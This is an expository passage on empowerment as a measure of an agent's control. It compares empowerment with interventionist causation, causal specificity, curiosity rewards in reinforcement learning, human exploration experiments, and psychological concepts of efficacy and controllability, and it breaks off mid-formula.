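The idea that causes are means of controlling their effects is older than empowerment, and philosophers have debated it at length. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if and only if a free agent could effectively bring about the second by bringing about the first. This is probably the theory of causation closest in spirit to empowerment.

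James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, argues that freedom is the wrong requirement. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm. Suppose an experimenter looks up the air pressure each day and sets the needle to match. Even if the experimenter chooses to do this freely, the needle still predicts the storm without causing it.

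Woodward's alternative states which causal properties a manipulation must have. An intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, must meet four conditions:

1. It alone determines the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer do.
2. It does not directly affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. It does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
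4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the route from the intervention through X to Y.

X causes Y if some intervention of this kind on X would change Y. The experimenter with the barometer violates the third condition, and so does the woman with her sunglasses, since sunshine affects both her choice and the fountain. The conditions don't require a person to act, so a natural event can also be an intervention.

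A doctor who gives patients an inert drug may violate the second condition. The patients get better because they expect to, not because of anything in the pill. The doctor still has some control over their recovery, since handing over the pill brings it about, and a calculation of the doctor's empowerment would be correct to include it. But it would be wrong to infer that the drug works. Empowerment concerns the effects of the agent's whole action, while a causal model must also specify which part of the action produced them.

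Critics have long objected that such theories are circular, since all of Woodward's conditions use a causal notion. Woodward accepts that the account can't reduce causation to something non-causal but denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether X causes Y, we need to know other causal facts, such as where the intervention came from, but not the one in question. Empowerment has the same limitation, because we can't calculate it from a record of actions and outcomes without knowing, or assuming, that the actions were suitable interventions.

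In practice, an agent can meet a workable version of the conditions without abandoning all its habits. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied "soft" interventions, which add an independent source of variation without removing the existing ones. For example, an experimenter can give people random amounts of money on top of what they already earn. An agent that mostly acts from habit does something similar when it occasionally makes an arbitrary choice.

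### Causal specificity

Woodward's test establishes whether a causal relation exists, but it doesn't distinguish a dimmer from a switch. The philosophical concept of causal specificity does, and part of its history is a puzzle about a murder.

Suppose a gunman shoots and kills a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The first gunman caused the death, but the death doesn't depend on whether he fired, because the victim would have died anyway. In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2000) tried to solve puzzles of this sort, restricting the theory to deterministic laws. Jovanovic (2025) explains in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* that Lewis replaced simple dependence between two events with a pattern of dependence between many "alterations" of them, which are roughly versions of an event that differ in whether, when or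 how it happens. If the first gunman had fired a second later or aimed lower, the victim would have died a little later or from a different wound. Slight changes to the second gunman's preparations would have made no such difference.

Empowerment also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. If the only outcomes are that the victim lives or dies, the first gunman's choice gives him zero bits of control, but if they include the time and manner of death, it gives him some. The gunman caused the death under either description, so a score of zero doesn't show that an action wasn't a cause.

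Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connected specificity with Lewis's concept of influence and illustrated it with a radio. The on/off switch determines whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which of many stations the listener hears. Both are causes of what comes out of the speaker, but the dial allows much finer control.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) quantified this idea in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting values of its effect, and they applied it to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. If a radio is on and its dial selects among 64 equally frequent stations, the dial has a specificity of 6 bits, while the on/off switch can never have more than 1. When the radio is off, the dial has a specificity of zero, so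 specificity depends on the state of other causes. The formula is the same as for mutual information between actions and outcomes, except that the cause need not be anyone's action. Philosophers of biology and researchers in artificial life thus arrived at nearly the same quantity while asking different questions.

Mutual information doesn't cover everything that Woodward meant by specificity, however. Woodward also connected the word with the ideal of one cause for one effect. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) proposes a second measure for this, based on a quantity that information theorists call the variation of information:

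H(S|A) + H(A|S)

The sum is zero when each action has its own outcome and each outcome its own action. A reliable switch and a reliable eight-level dial both score zero, although their mutual information is 1 bit and 3 bits respectively. The sum is 1 bit for the dial whose eight positions work in pairs and 2 bits for the noisy ring dial, although both have 2 bits of mutual information. Empowerment therefore measures how wide the choice of effects is, but not how close causes and effects are to a one-to-one pairing.

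### Which mixture of actions?

Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity has no definite value until one chooses a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Three common choices are to treat every state as equally likely, to use the frequencies that actually occur, and to pick the distribution that gives the largest value, as empowerment does.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is the best-known advocate of the even mixture. Hoel's effective information is the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter sets the cause to each of its states equally often. One can write it as a difference between two terms. If the effect has n possible states, then

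Determinism = log₂ n − H(S|A)

Degeneracy = log₂ n − H(S)

Effective information = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism is high when each action has a predictable result, and degeneracy is high when many actions lead to the same few results. The log₂ n cancels, leaving H(S) − H(S|A).

A lamp with eight possible colours and a dial with eight positions can show how much the mixture matters. Its owner turns the dial to position 8 on nine evenings in ten and uses the other seven equally often on the rest. The table gives the mutual information in bits for three ways of wiring the dial.

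| Wiring | Even use | Actual use | Best use (empowerment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position gives its own colour | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Position 8 gives white, the other seven all give red | 0.54 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Position 8 gives white, the other seven give a random colour other than white | 0.54 | 0.47 | 1 |

The last two dials both have 0.54 bits of effective information, but for different reasons. The red-and-white dial has 3 bits of determinism, from which 2.46 bits of degeneracy are subtracted. The partly random dial has 0.54 bits of determinism and no degeneracy.

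Because effective information uses the even mixture, removing six of that dial's seven red positions would raise its effective information from 0.54 bits to 1, although the owner could do nothing new. Describing the partly random dial as having just two settings, "white" and "not white", also raises its effective information to 1. Hoel calls increases like this causal emergence and takes them as evidence that a coarser description can have more causal power than a finer one. Empowerment is 1 bit under every one of these descriptions, because the best mixture already chooses white half the time. Whether that counts against causal emergence or against capacity depends on whether one thinks causal power should vary with the description. For measuring an agent's control, capacity seems the better choice, since relabelling a dial doesn't give anyone more control over a lamp.

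The case for using actual frequencies comes from statistics. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) distinguish the factual influence of a cause, which mutual information measures, from its potential influence, which capacity measures. They prefer factual influence because capacity can depend on states of the cause that rarely or never occur, and the effects of those states are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is a good reason when a researcher has only records, but an agent can often try the rare action and see what happens, unless the action might kill it.

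All three approaches also need a list of the states to consider. According to *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity*, DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of the order of amino acids in a protein, provided that one measures specificity over the relevant biological possibilities rather than all physically or logically possible states. Empowerment is restricted in an equivalent way, to the actions available to the agent. For example, a concert pianist can produce far more distinguishable performances than a toddler can on the same 88 keys.

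### Objections to mutual information as causal strength

Janzing and colleagues wanted to measure the strength of individual arrows in a causal diagram. They propose, among other requirements, that deleting an arrow with zero strength should leave the diagram accurate. Several popular measures fail this test, and the staircase lamp with a switch at each end shows why.

Suppose the upper switch is equally likely to be up or down, and people move the two switches independently. The lower switch then has no correlation with the lamp, because the lamp is on half the time whether the lower switch is up or down. Its mutual information with the lamp is zero, and so is its average causal effect, the usual measure in drug trials, which compares how often the outcome occurs with and without the cause. But the lower switch still affects the lamp, and an electrician would be seriously mistaken to delete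 it from the wiring diagram.

One remedy is to calculate the mutual information separately for each position of the upper switch and take the average. This is conditional mutual information, and it gives the correct answer of 1 bit. But if someone always moves the two switches together, the upper switch's position reveals the lower one's. The lower switch then adds no information, so the measure falls to zero even though the wiring is unchanged.

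Information flow has a similar problem. Ignoring the upper switch gives zero flow from the lower switch to the lamp when the two switches move independently. Fixing the upper switch by intervention gives zero flow when the lower switch is a perfect copy of the upper. This flow also depends on which switch copies the other, which Janzing and colleagues think should be irrelevant to how strongly the lower switch affects the lamp.

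In their own solution, an arrow is like a wire that an attacker cuts. The attacker then feeds the loose end random values, in the same proportions as the original signal but independent of everything else. They measure the arrow's strength as the relative entropy between the whole system's probabilities before and after the cut. For the staircase lamp, the result is 1 bit in both cases. When the switches always move together, for instance, the lamp never lights, but after the attacker cuts the lower wire, it lights half the time.

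They also give the example of a vaccine that elderly people request more often than young people, and that fails more often in the elderly. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for them. The strength of the arrow measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

The objection about switches that move together does not apply to empowerment, because empowerment does not depend on the agent's habits. Someone at the bottom of the stairs who can see the position of the upper switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, even if they have always moved the switches as a pair.

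The same answer applies to an objection to directed information, the variant of mutual information that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig use for closed-loop empowerment. Suppose two players each copy the other's previous move. Each player's move completely determines the other's next move, but the second player's own past moves already predict its next one, so directed information from the first player to the second is zero. Janzing and colleagues regard this as a failure of the measure. Empowerment avoids the problem because it is a maximum over every policy the first player could adopt. If that player moved at random, each move would still determine the other player's next one, and the directed information would be 1 bit per step.

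The objection about the hidden switch applies. For someone who doesn't know the upper switch's position, the lower switch provides zero bits of empowerment over the lamp, even though it is a cause of the light. An agent with zero empowerment can't use its action to choose between outcomes, but the action may still belong in a causal diagram.

Janzing and colleagues also require the strength of an arrow to equal the mutual information between its two variables when nothing else connects them. This rules out capacity by definition. But they say that not every reasonable measure has to satisfy their requirements, so this doesn't seem to refute capacity as a measure of causation. One requirement can also be used without adopting the rest. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) relies on the requirement that an arrow be at least as strong as the conditional mutual information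 it accounts for, which gives a lower limit for any measure that meets that requirement.

### Causes without empowerment

Gopnik claims, much more boldly than Klyubin's group did, that causal relations just are the relations that "support an agent's interventions". On this view, the world may have no causal structure independent of agents, though it does have such a spatial structure. Collisions, beliefs and desires, and the laws of physics are very different, but they all let someone change one variable by changing another. This is why Gopnik expects that gaining empowerment leads to learning causes.

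Woodward's version of interventionism gives this view less support than it might seem to. It doesn't make causal claims depend on the existence of people. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon, and there may be no physically possible way to move it without also disturbing the tides directly. Woodward answers that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different. Yiu and colleagues similarly require only that the intervention be conceivable.

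That answer preserves the causal claim but doesn't determine the number of bits. Nobody can move the moon, so everyone's actual empowerment over the tides through it is zero. We could imagine a giant who could move it, but the giant's empowerment would depend on how many positions we allowed and how precisely the giant could measure the sea, neither of which is determined by gravity.

Gopnik also argues that engineers create causal relations. Before anyone built the car, pressing the pedal had no connection with acceleration. This seems right, but another example is less convincing. Gopnik suggests that a stick lying on the forest floor may have no causal relation to fetching a toy, but that the same stick in a toddler's hands does have one. By Woodward's test, the stick could already move toys while it was on the ground, since an intervention that swept it against a toy would have moved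 the toy. Picking it up changed the toddler's empowerment, not what the stick could cause.

Measurements on two entangled particles can have correlated results even when the particles are far apart, and a law of nature connects the results. Some philosophical theories would count this as causation. A test based on control would not, because no one can use one particle to send a signal to the other, and so the capacity from an experimenter's choice at one end to the results at the other is zero. Woodward notes that most physicists also deny that the relation is causal, although philosophers disagree about it.

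Effects that the agent never senses don't count towards empowerment, but a man who unknowingly poisons fish ten miles downstream has still caused their deaths. Even when an agent can sense the outcome, separate effects may cancel. Suppose opening a window cools a room, but a contact on the frame turns up the heating exactly enough to compensate. The temperature doesn't change, so the window gives no control over it. Woodward would call the window a direct cause of the temperature but not a net cause, and empowerment measures only net effects.

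Conversely, a cause can have enormous effects but carry few bits. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses cases in which a particular protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. If the protein is either present or absent, it can't carry more than 1 bit, however complicated the body part is. Similarly, a treatment that raises the survival rate for a disease from 45% to 55% saves one patient in ten, but a doctor who decides whether to give it has only 0.007 bits of control over whether a given patient lives. Someone using a reliable eight-level dimmer has more than 400 times as many bits of control over the light.

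Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal theories don't fully capture the connection they see between empowerment and causation. In standard causal diagrams, an intervention comes from outside the system, but real experimenters choose what to do next based on their current model, which earlier results have shaped. This needn't invalidate the experiment, because Woodward's third condition excludes only influences that also reach the outcome by another route. If a child turns a dial because of a theory about dials, the theory affects the lamp only through the child's hand. But if the child turns the dial because the lamp has just flickered, whatever made it flicker may also affect what the lamp does next, and the child could easily attribute that effect to the dial.

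## How does empowerment differ from seeking novelty?

Reinforcement-learning researchers have written at least five meanings of curiosity as formulas for an intrinsic reward: novelty, surprise, the entropy of visited states, information gain and learning progress. Empowerment is different from all five. The standard test case is a television that shows only static, which an agent pursuing some of these rewards would watch forever.

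### Five kinds of curiosity

If a television had three pixels, each turning black or white at random every second, it could show eight pictures, all equally likely.

Count-based novelty is high for states that the agent has seldom visited. A state is any situation the agent can distinguish from others, such as being in a certain room or seeing a certain picture. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, define it as

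Novelty = log₂(1/p(s))

where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state s. (A small correction keeps the value finite for states it has never visited.) If the agent only ever watches the television, each picture eventually takes up an eighth of its time, so every picture is worth 3 bits however long the agent has been watching. A stricter rule that rewarded only the first sight of each picture would stop paying after eight pictures. On a realistic screen this would hardly help, because a hundred black-or-white pixels already have more than 10³⁰ possible pictures.

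Surprise depends on what the agent expected:

Surprise = log₂(1/p(s′|s,a))

Here p is the agent's own estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Many programs instead use prediction error, the distance between the observation they predicted and the one they received. A solar eclipse is novel to most people who watch it, but it isn't surprising, since astronomers have predicted it to the second. Television static is both novel and surprising. Even a viewer who knows exactly how the television works can't predict the next picture, so each one carries 3 bits of surprise.

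The entropy of visited states describes an agent's behaviour as a whole. It uses the same formula as the entropy of outcomes, but p(s) is now the share of time the agent spends in state s over the long run. Gruaz and colleagues show that this entropy equals the average novelty reward, so a far-sighted novelty seeker ends up dividing its time almost evenly among the states it can reach. Each picture on a television counts as a separate state, so the agent spends much of its time watching. In a world of eight rooms and the eight pictures on the three-pixel screen, it watches about half the time. With a ten-pixel screen, the share rises to about 99%.

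An agent can visit many states without having any choice about them. A passenger on a big wheel that stops at 32 positions has 5 bits of state entropy. The passenger's empowerment over the ride is zero, because nothing they do affects where the wheel stops.

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If the agent assigns a probability to each possible model m of the world, then

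Information gain = Σ p_new(m) log₂(p_new(m)/p_old(m))

The sum is zero if the observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Suppose a viewer watches a single pixel and starts out considering every probability of white, from 0 to 1, equally likely. On average, the first flicker provides 0.28 bits of information about that probability. The next flicker provides an average of 0.06 bits after five white and five black flickers, and 0.007 bits after fifty of each, although the surprise is 1 bit in all three cases.

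Uncertainty is epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if no amount of data would. After the first ten flickers, 0.06 bits of the viewer's uncertainty about the next one are epistemic and 0.94 bits are aleatoric. A reward for surprise includes both parts, while a reward for information gain includes only the epistemic part.

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions:

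Learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this reward and the one based on prediction error to two papers Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that used learning progress in the Playground Experiment. The robot could move its legs and head and make sounds with a simulated vocal tract, and it favoured the experiments that were improving its predictions the most.

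A program rewarded for learning progress should get no reward from watching static once it has learned that the picture is random, because its predictions can't improve. In practice, this depends on how the program measures its errors. Suppose it predicts a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the actual value. If it predicts 0.5 and the pixel is white (1), it adjusts to 0.55. Its error for that flicker falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so it gets a reward, although it is no better at predicting the next flicker.

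Two recent methods address this by training a second network to estimate errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the second network to estimate how large an error the previous version of the model would typically have made. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the resulting reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. Bhaskara and Wang's second network estimates how much error will remain after learning is over, and the agent earns a reward only for error above that level. On a partly random grid, their agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents that sought out prediction error or squares they had rarely visited.

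The table compares the three-pixel television with a reliable eight-level dimmer, assuming the agent fully understands both devices and sees every picture or brightness equally often.

| Reward | Television showing static (bits) | Eight-level dimmer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty, or entropy of visited states | 3 | 3 |
| Surprise | 3 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
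| Empowerment | 0 | 3 |

Empowerment is the only reward in the table that favours the dimmer. It is the opposite of surprise here, and it differs from information gain and learning progress, which are zero for any device the agent already understands.

### Static with a remote control

The television offers no empowerment, for the same reason that the wheel-of-fortune dial offers none. A viewer who can look away has 1 bit of empowerment, because they can choose between seeing static and seeing the wall, but a choice between two differently coloured walls would give them just as much.

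Suppose the viewer now has a remote control with one button. The picture stays the same until the viewer presses the button, which replaces the picture with one of the eight at random. Each press still brings 3 bits of surprise. Empowerment is 0.72 bits, since the viewer can choose between keeping the picture and (usually) changing it. More pixels would increase the surprise without limit, but empowerment could never exceed 1 bit. The remote would need a separate button for each picture to give 3 bits of empowerment.

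Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the only external reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents that sought only this reward never found it. Curious agents, which also sought prediction error, typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agents could switch to a random channel by remote control. The curious agents learned much more slowly, although some still mastered the maze after long training.

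One of the two kinds of agent in that experiment predicted only those features of a scene that helped it work out which action it had just taken, so it could ignore noise it didn't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this protection fails when the agent has the remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise. Hou and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated car that had to explore a valley. An agent with this protection normally visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed, but only 13% when the researchers added an action that replaced the car's readings with random numbers. Their own agent, which sought learning progress, coped best with the noise: its coverage fell only from 77% to 67%. Several other methods explored more than it did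 when there was no noise.

### Can noise trap information gain?

Seeking information gain does not in itself trap an agent into watching noise. In the single-pixel calculation, a viewer who has learned that the pixel is random gains almost no information from watching it further. Many discussions of curiosity nevertheless list information gain among the rewards that make agents vulnerable to this trap. Mantiuk and colleagues do so in their introduction, and some of their simulated agents did get stuck.

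Researchers use the term for two quantities, which causes part of the confusion. The first, defined above, is information about how the world works. The second is information about the world's current state. In Belikov's example of a fair die, an observer gains 2.58 bits of the second kind from each throw by seeing which of the six faces came up, even if the observer already knows the die is fair. An agent that seeks this kind of information can keep watching static indefinitely, because each new frame provides more of it.

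Mantiuk and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One used Dreamer, a program that learns its own compressed description of the world from images, and was rewarded according to how much the latest image changed its belief about the current state. When walls moved at random, each image revealed their current positions, so the reward never ran out. The agent kept watching the walls and seldom reached the goal.

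Their other agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result, and its reward did measure changes in beliefs about how the world works. It still spent too long on slippery ice, where its moves had random results, probably in part because of how it learned. After a single observation, it became almost certain that the same action would have the same result again. This was correct for ordinary floor tiles, so it learned them in one step, but on ice each different result forced it to revise its estimates. Random processes also generally take longer to learn, because estimating probabilities requires many observations. An agent that seeks information gain can therefore waste a lot of time on noise, but if it keeps learning properly, it will eventually stop seeking it out.

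### A device with nothing left to teach

A person can learn everything about an eight-level dimmer in a few minutes. After that, the dimmer provides no further information gain, but its empowerment stays at 3 bits for as long as it works. An agent that seeks only empowerment therefore has no reason to leave the dimmer for an unfamiliar device unless it expects that device to offer more control.

Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to the pull of computer games, which offer many outcomes and reliable control over them. Even keen players eventually have to stop and eat, so Belikov proposes giving artificial agents a limited supply of energy. As the energy runs down, their actions become less reliable and their empowerment falls. This would give them a reason to leave the toy and look for food, even without a reward for eating. This is a proposed experiment, and Belikov reports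 no results.

### Simulated explorers

Gruaz and colleagues compared these rewards in randomly generated environments. Each environment had 100 states, most of them in four rooms of 16 states joined by corridors. There were five types:

- Neutral environments had no special rooms.
- Sink environments had a room that was easy to enter from elsewhere, with 50 extra one-way connections leading in.
- Source environments had a room with 50 extra one-way connections leading out, so it offered many choices.
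- Stochastic environments had a room where actions had partly random results.
- Mixed environments had one room of each kind.

The researchers generated 50 environments of each type and let the agents explore for 2,000 steps, starting with no knowledge of the layout. They measured how many states each agent had missed, how accurately it had learned the results of its actions, and how evenly it had spread its visits across states. Besides novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, they tested two less common rewards and an agent that moved at random.

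Novelty seekers spread their visits most evenly. Agents that sought information gain or surprise were generally better at finding states and learning accurate models, because they tried actions whose results they didn't know. But trying everything is a bad strategy when many actions lead back to a sink room, so novelty seekers found new states fastest in those environments. They learned poor models when there was a source room, because an accurate model required many visits to the same few states and they avoided going back. In almost all of 135 types of environment with varied layouts, an equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures.

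Agents that sought empowerment explored badly everywhere. They sought experienced empowerment, which the paper calls naive empowerment. Before an agent has tried any of the actions in a state, it considers each of the 100 states an equally likely result of every action. The outcome entropy is then 6.6 bits, and knowing the action doesn't reduce it, so the state appears to offer no control. An unexplored room therefore looks like a room full of wheel-of-fortune dials. As a result, the agents stayed where they already knew what their actions did, usually in the sink room.

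Gruaz and colleagues warn against concluding that empowerment is useless, because its inventors never meant it to make agents explore. Some agents built to seek empowerment have explored well, but their rewards resembled a combination of empowerment and information gain.

A further experiment gave the agents perfect knowledge of the mixed environments from the start, and each type behaved as its formula predicts. Surprise seekers spent much of their time in the random room, where outcomes stay surprising even to an agent that knows the environment perfectly. Agents that sought information gain had nothing left to learn, so they wandered at random. Empowerment seekers spent most of their time in the source room, where they had the most control.

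The rewards can be much harder to distinguish while an agent is still learning. For an agent that moved at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, while empowerment was negatively correlated with all the other rewards. Surprise and information gain are both high when an agent tries something unfamiliar, so we can't learn much about which of the two a child wants by watching the child try an unfamiliar toy. It would be more informative to watch what the child does once the toy is familiar.

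Mantiuk and colleagues tested agents in a grid with lava, which killed them, and ice, on which they could slip into the lava. Each agent started in a corner and could reach the rest of the grid only through a narrow gap. Among the agents that kept tables of results, the one rewarded for information gain discovered the most states over 10,000 steps but died often. The one rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The one rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and discovered the most states per death.

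The agents that used Dreamer showed similar but weaker differences. The empowerment seeker explored all of its starting corner but never got through the gap. The novelty seeker failed because Dreamer's descriptions of familiar places kept changing slightly as it learned, so the agent could collect novelty rewards while moving back and forth between a few states.

The researchers also trained the Dreamer agents in four simpler settings, with and without danger and with and without randomness, then tested how well the agents reached goals in new layouts. Seeking novelty or information gain prepared agents better for predictable settings, while seeking empowerment prepared them better for random ones. In the predictable settings, the empowerment seekers settled in what the researchers call a "comfort zone", usually far from walls and lava. Where objects moved at random, standing still no longer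 preserved their control, so they kept moving and learned more. Combining empowerment with information gain usually worked at least as well as using either alone.

These simulations support treating information gain and empowerment as complements, but neither study tested empowerment at its strongest. In both, agents looked only one step ahead, so they could not see that a narrow gap might lead to a much larger area. For the Dreamer agents, Mantiuk and colleagues also calculated mutual information under random actions rather than under the mixture of actions that maximizes it. The lava and ice results come from five runs on a single map, so the exact balance between discovery and safety may differ elsewhere.

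### People in a random maze

People may be drawn to static. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to explore an unfamiliar network of pictures and analysed data from 57 of them. Each picture had three disks below it, and clicking on a disk brought up another picture. The task was to reach a goal picture five times. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where the goals were or how the pictures were connected.

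Six pictures formed a path to the goals. At each one, one disk led a step forward and another led back to a trap near the start. At the fourth picture, the remaining disk led into a region of 50 pictures with no rewards. There, two of the three disks brought up another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third always led back to the path. The researchers also made two of the goals practically impossible to reach, so each participant found the same goal every time. It was worth 2 francs to some people, 3 to others and 4 to the rest.

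People who had found only the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep looking, and they spent the most time in the random region. Their searches showed no sign of getting shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some participants kept exploring the region even after finding the 4-franc goal, though they knew there was nothing better to find. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this. When asked afterwards to draw the connections between the pictures, at least three quarters of participants correctly drew each link on the path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

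The researchers then fitted four computer models to people's choices. All four included a reward for money, and three added an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain. The novelty model best described most participants, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model also best reproduced the overall statistics of people's behaviour, including how long they spent in the random region. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The three models with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, and the researchers regard them more as summaries of behaviour than as theories of how people think.

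Empowerment was not among the models, but its prediction is fairly clear from the layout. On the path, the three disks led to three different results, so one-step empowerment was 1.58 bits. In the random region it was only 1 bit, because two of the disks had the same effect, so the only choice was to stay or leave. An agent that knew the layout and sought only one-step empowerment would have returned to the path immediately and stayed there, which people did not do. Looking further ahead would reduce the difference in empowerment between the two regions, since the path was always one click away. A model that combined empowerment with novelty might also fit as well as novelty alone.

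The experiment is evidence against the simple view that people avoid variety they can't control, but it is weaker evidence that they like randomness. Most participants had some hope of finding more money in the region, and they could leave it whenever they wanted. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore compare the task to switching channels or scrolling through social media rather than to staring at static. Their model also rewards unfamiliarity, not randomness. A novelty seeker would therefore also have been drawn to fifty unfamiliar pictures in a fixed order, but the experiment had no such region for comparison.

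## How does empowerment differ from efficacy?

Yiu and colleagues use "efficacy" for simple control, like that of a light switch, which can work perfectly and still give its user only two options. But psychologists had already used the word for decades, and its older meanings overlap with empowerment to different degrees.

Robert White wrote *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) when psychologists explained most behaviour by drives such as hunger and pain. Drives could not easily explain why well-fed animals explore or why children play for hours. White proposed another motive, effectance, which people satisfy by having an effect on their surroundings, and called the resulting pleasure a feeling of efficacy. He had varied, experimental behaviour in mind, and expected interest to fade once a situation offered no new possibilities. Effectance therefore involves more than efficacy in Yiu and colleagues'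 sense, since a plain switch would satisfy it only briefly. It also differs from empowerment, which doesn't fall as a device becomes familiar.

Self-efficacy, which Albert Bandura introduced in *Self-Efficacy* (1977), is a belief about one's own ability. Bandura distinguished it from the belief that an action will have a particular result. A man may be sure that running every morning would make him fitter but doubt that he could keep it up. Experienced empowerment depends on both beliefs, because it covers only the results an agent expects from actions it believes it can perform. But self-efficacy concerns one task at a time. Someone who is certain they can flip a switch has the maximum self-efficacy for that task but only 1 bit of empowerment.

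### Contingency

Contingency is the difference that an action makes to the probability of one effect:

ΔP = p(effect | action) − p(effect | no action)

If a lamp lights 89 times in 100 when someone presses a button and 11 times in 100 when they don't, the contingency is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. A perfect switch has a contingency of 1, the maximum. Each setting of a reliable dial also has a contingency of 1 with its own brightness, whether the dial has two settings or a thousand. But empowerment rises by 1 bit each time the number of reliable outcomes doubles.

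Contingency doesn't measure how many outcomes a person can reliably choose between, as Yiu and colleagues' star machines show. Besides the one-size machine, the researchers used one that makes three sizes at random and one with three slots that each reliably make a different size. Suppose that a participant may also leave a machine alone, in which case no star appears. The contingency between using a machine and getting a star is 1 for all three. The one-size and random machines each give 1 bit of empowerment, because the participant can choose only between a star and no star. (Both give zero if the participant has to use them.) The three-slot machine gives 2 bits, because it offers four reliable outcomes, including no star.

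Early theories of goal-directed behaviour applied contingency to rewards. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, objects that this mixes up what an action does with how much the person currently wants the result. Suppose one lever delivers food and another delivers water. For someone equally hungry and thirsty, switching levers doesn't change the chance of getting something they want. If they then eat a large meal without drinking, the choice of lever matters a great deal, although the levers work as before. The choice gives 1 bit of control both before and after the meal.

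### Predictability and control

People can predict the time of tomorrow's sunrise almost perfectly, but they have no control over it. They can therefore overestimate their control if they judge it by how well they can predict what happens. To judge it correctly, they have to check whether knowing their own action improves the prediction.

Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, tested how people infer whether their actions control what happens. Participants explored sequences of geometric shapes and then predicted what would follow. In some periods their actions determined the next shape, while in others the shapes followed one another regardless of what participants did.

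The researchers described the participants' reasoning with two models. A "spectator" model predicts the next shape from the current one alone, while an "actor" model also uses the person's action. Both models learn from each transition, and the difference between their prediction errors estimates controllability.

Suppose that a circle is on the screen, and that pressing left brings up a triangle while pressing right brings up a square. If the person presses each button half the time, the spectator model can't tell which shape is coming and has 1 bit of uncertainty. The actor model has none, so its advantage is 1 bit. If a triangle always follows a circle, both models predict it perfectly and the advantage is zero. It is also zero if the next shape is random, because both models then do equally badly. After enough learning, the actor model's average advantage in bits is the conditional mutual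 information between the action and the next state:

I(A;S′|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,A)

Here S is the current state and S′ is the next one.

Participants behaved as if they were comparing the two models, and activity in several brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex, varied with changes in estimated controllability. After inescapable stressors, people gave lower estimates of controllability and relied more on the spectator model, to a degree that depended on their anxiety. So a person who has recently been helpless can experience less empowerment in the same environment, even if their actual empowerment hasn't changed.

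Some actions are better tests of control than others. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (2022) applied similar models to a simpler version of the task and added a model of someone who already knows how the possible environments work. Such a person can choose informative actions from the start, such as returning to the same shape and pressing the other button. In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* (2025), participants' results depended partly on another person's performance. Participants deliberately performed worse, which makes sense only as a test of their own influence.

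These tasks measured whether people recognise control. To find out whether they want it, researchers have to offer them a choice between situations that differ in control but are otherwise as similar as possible.

### Choosing between gambling rooms

Liljeholm's measure for such experiments is instrumental divergence, which is the difference between the outcome distributions of the available actions. It is zero if every action has the same chances of producing each outcome, and high if the actions tend to produce different outcomes. For two actions with outcome probabilities P₁(s) and P₂(s), whose average is P*(s), the formula is

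Divergence = ½ Σ P₁(s) log₂(P₁(s)/P*(s)) + ½ Σ P₂(s) log₂(P₂(s)/P*(s))

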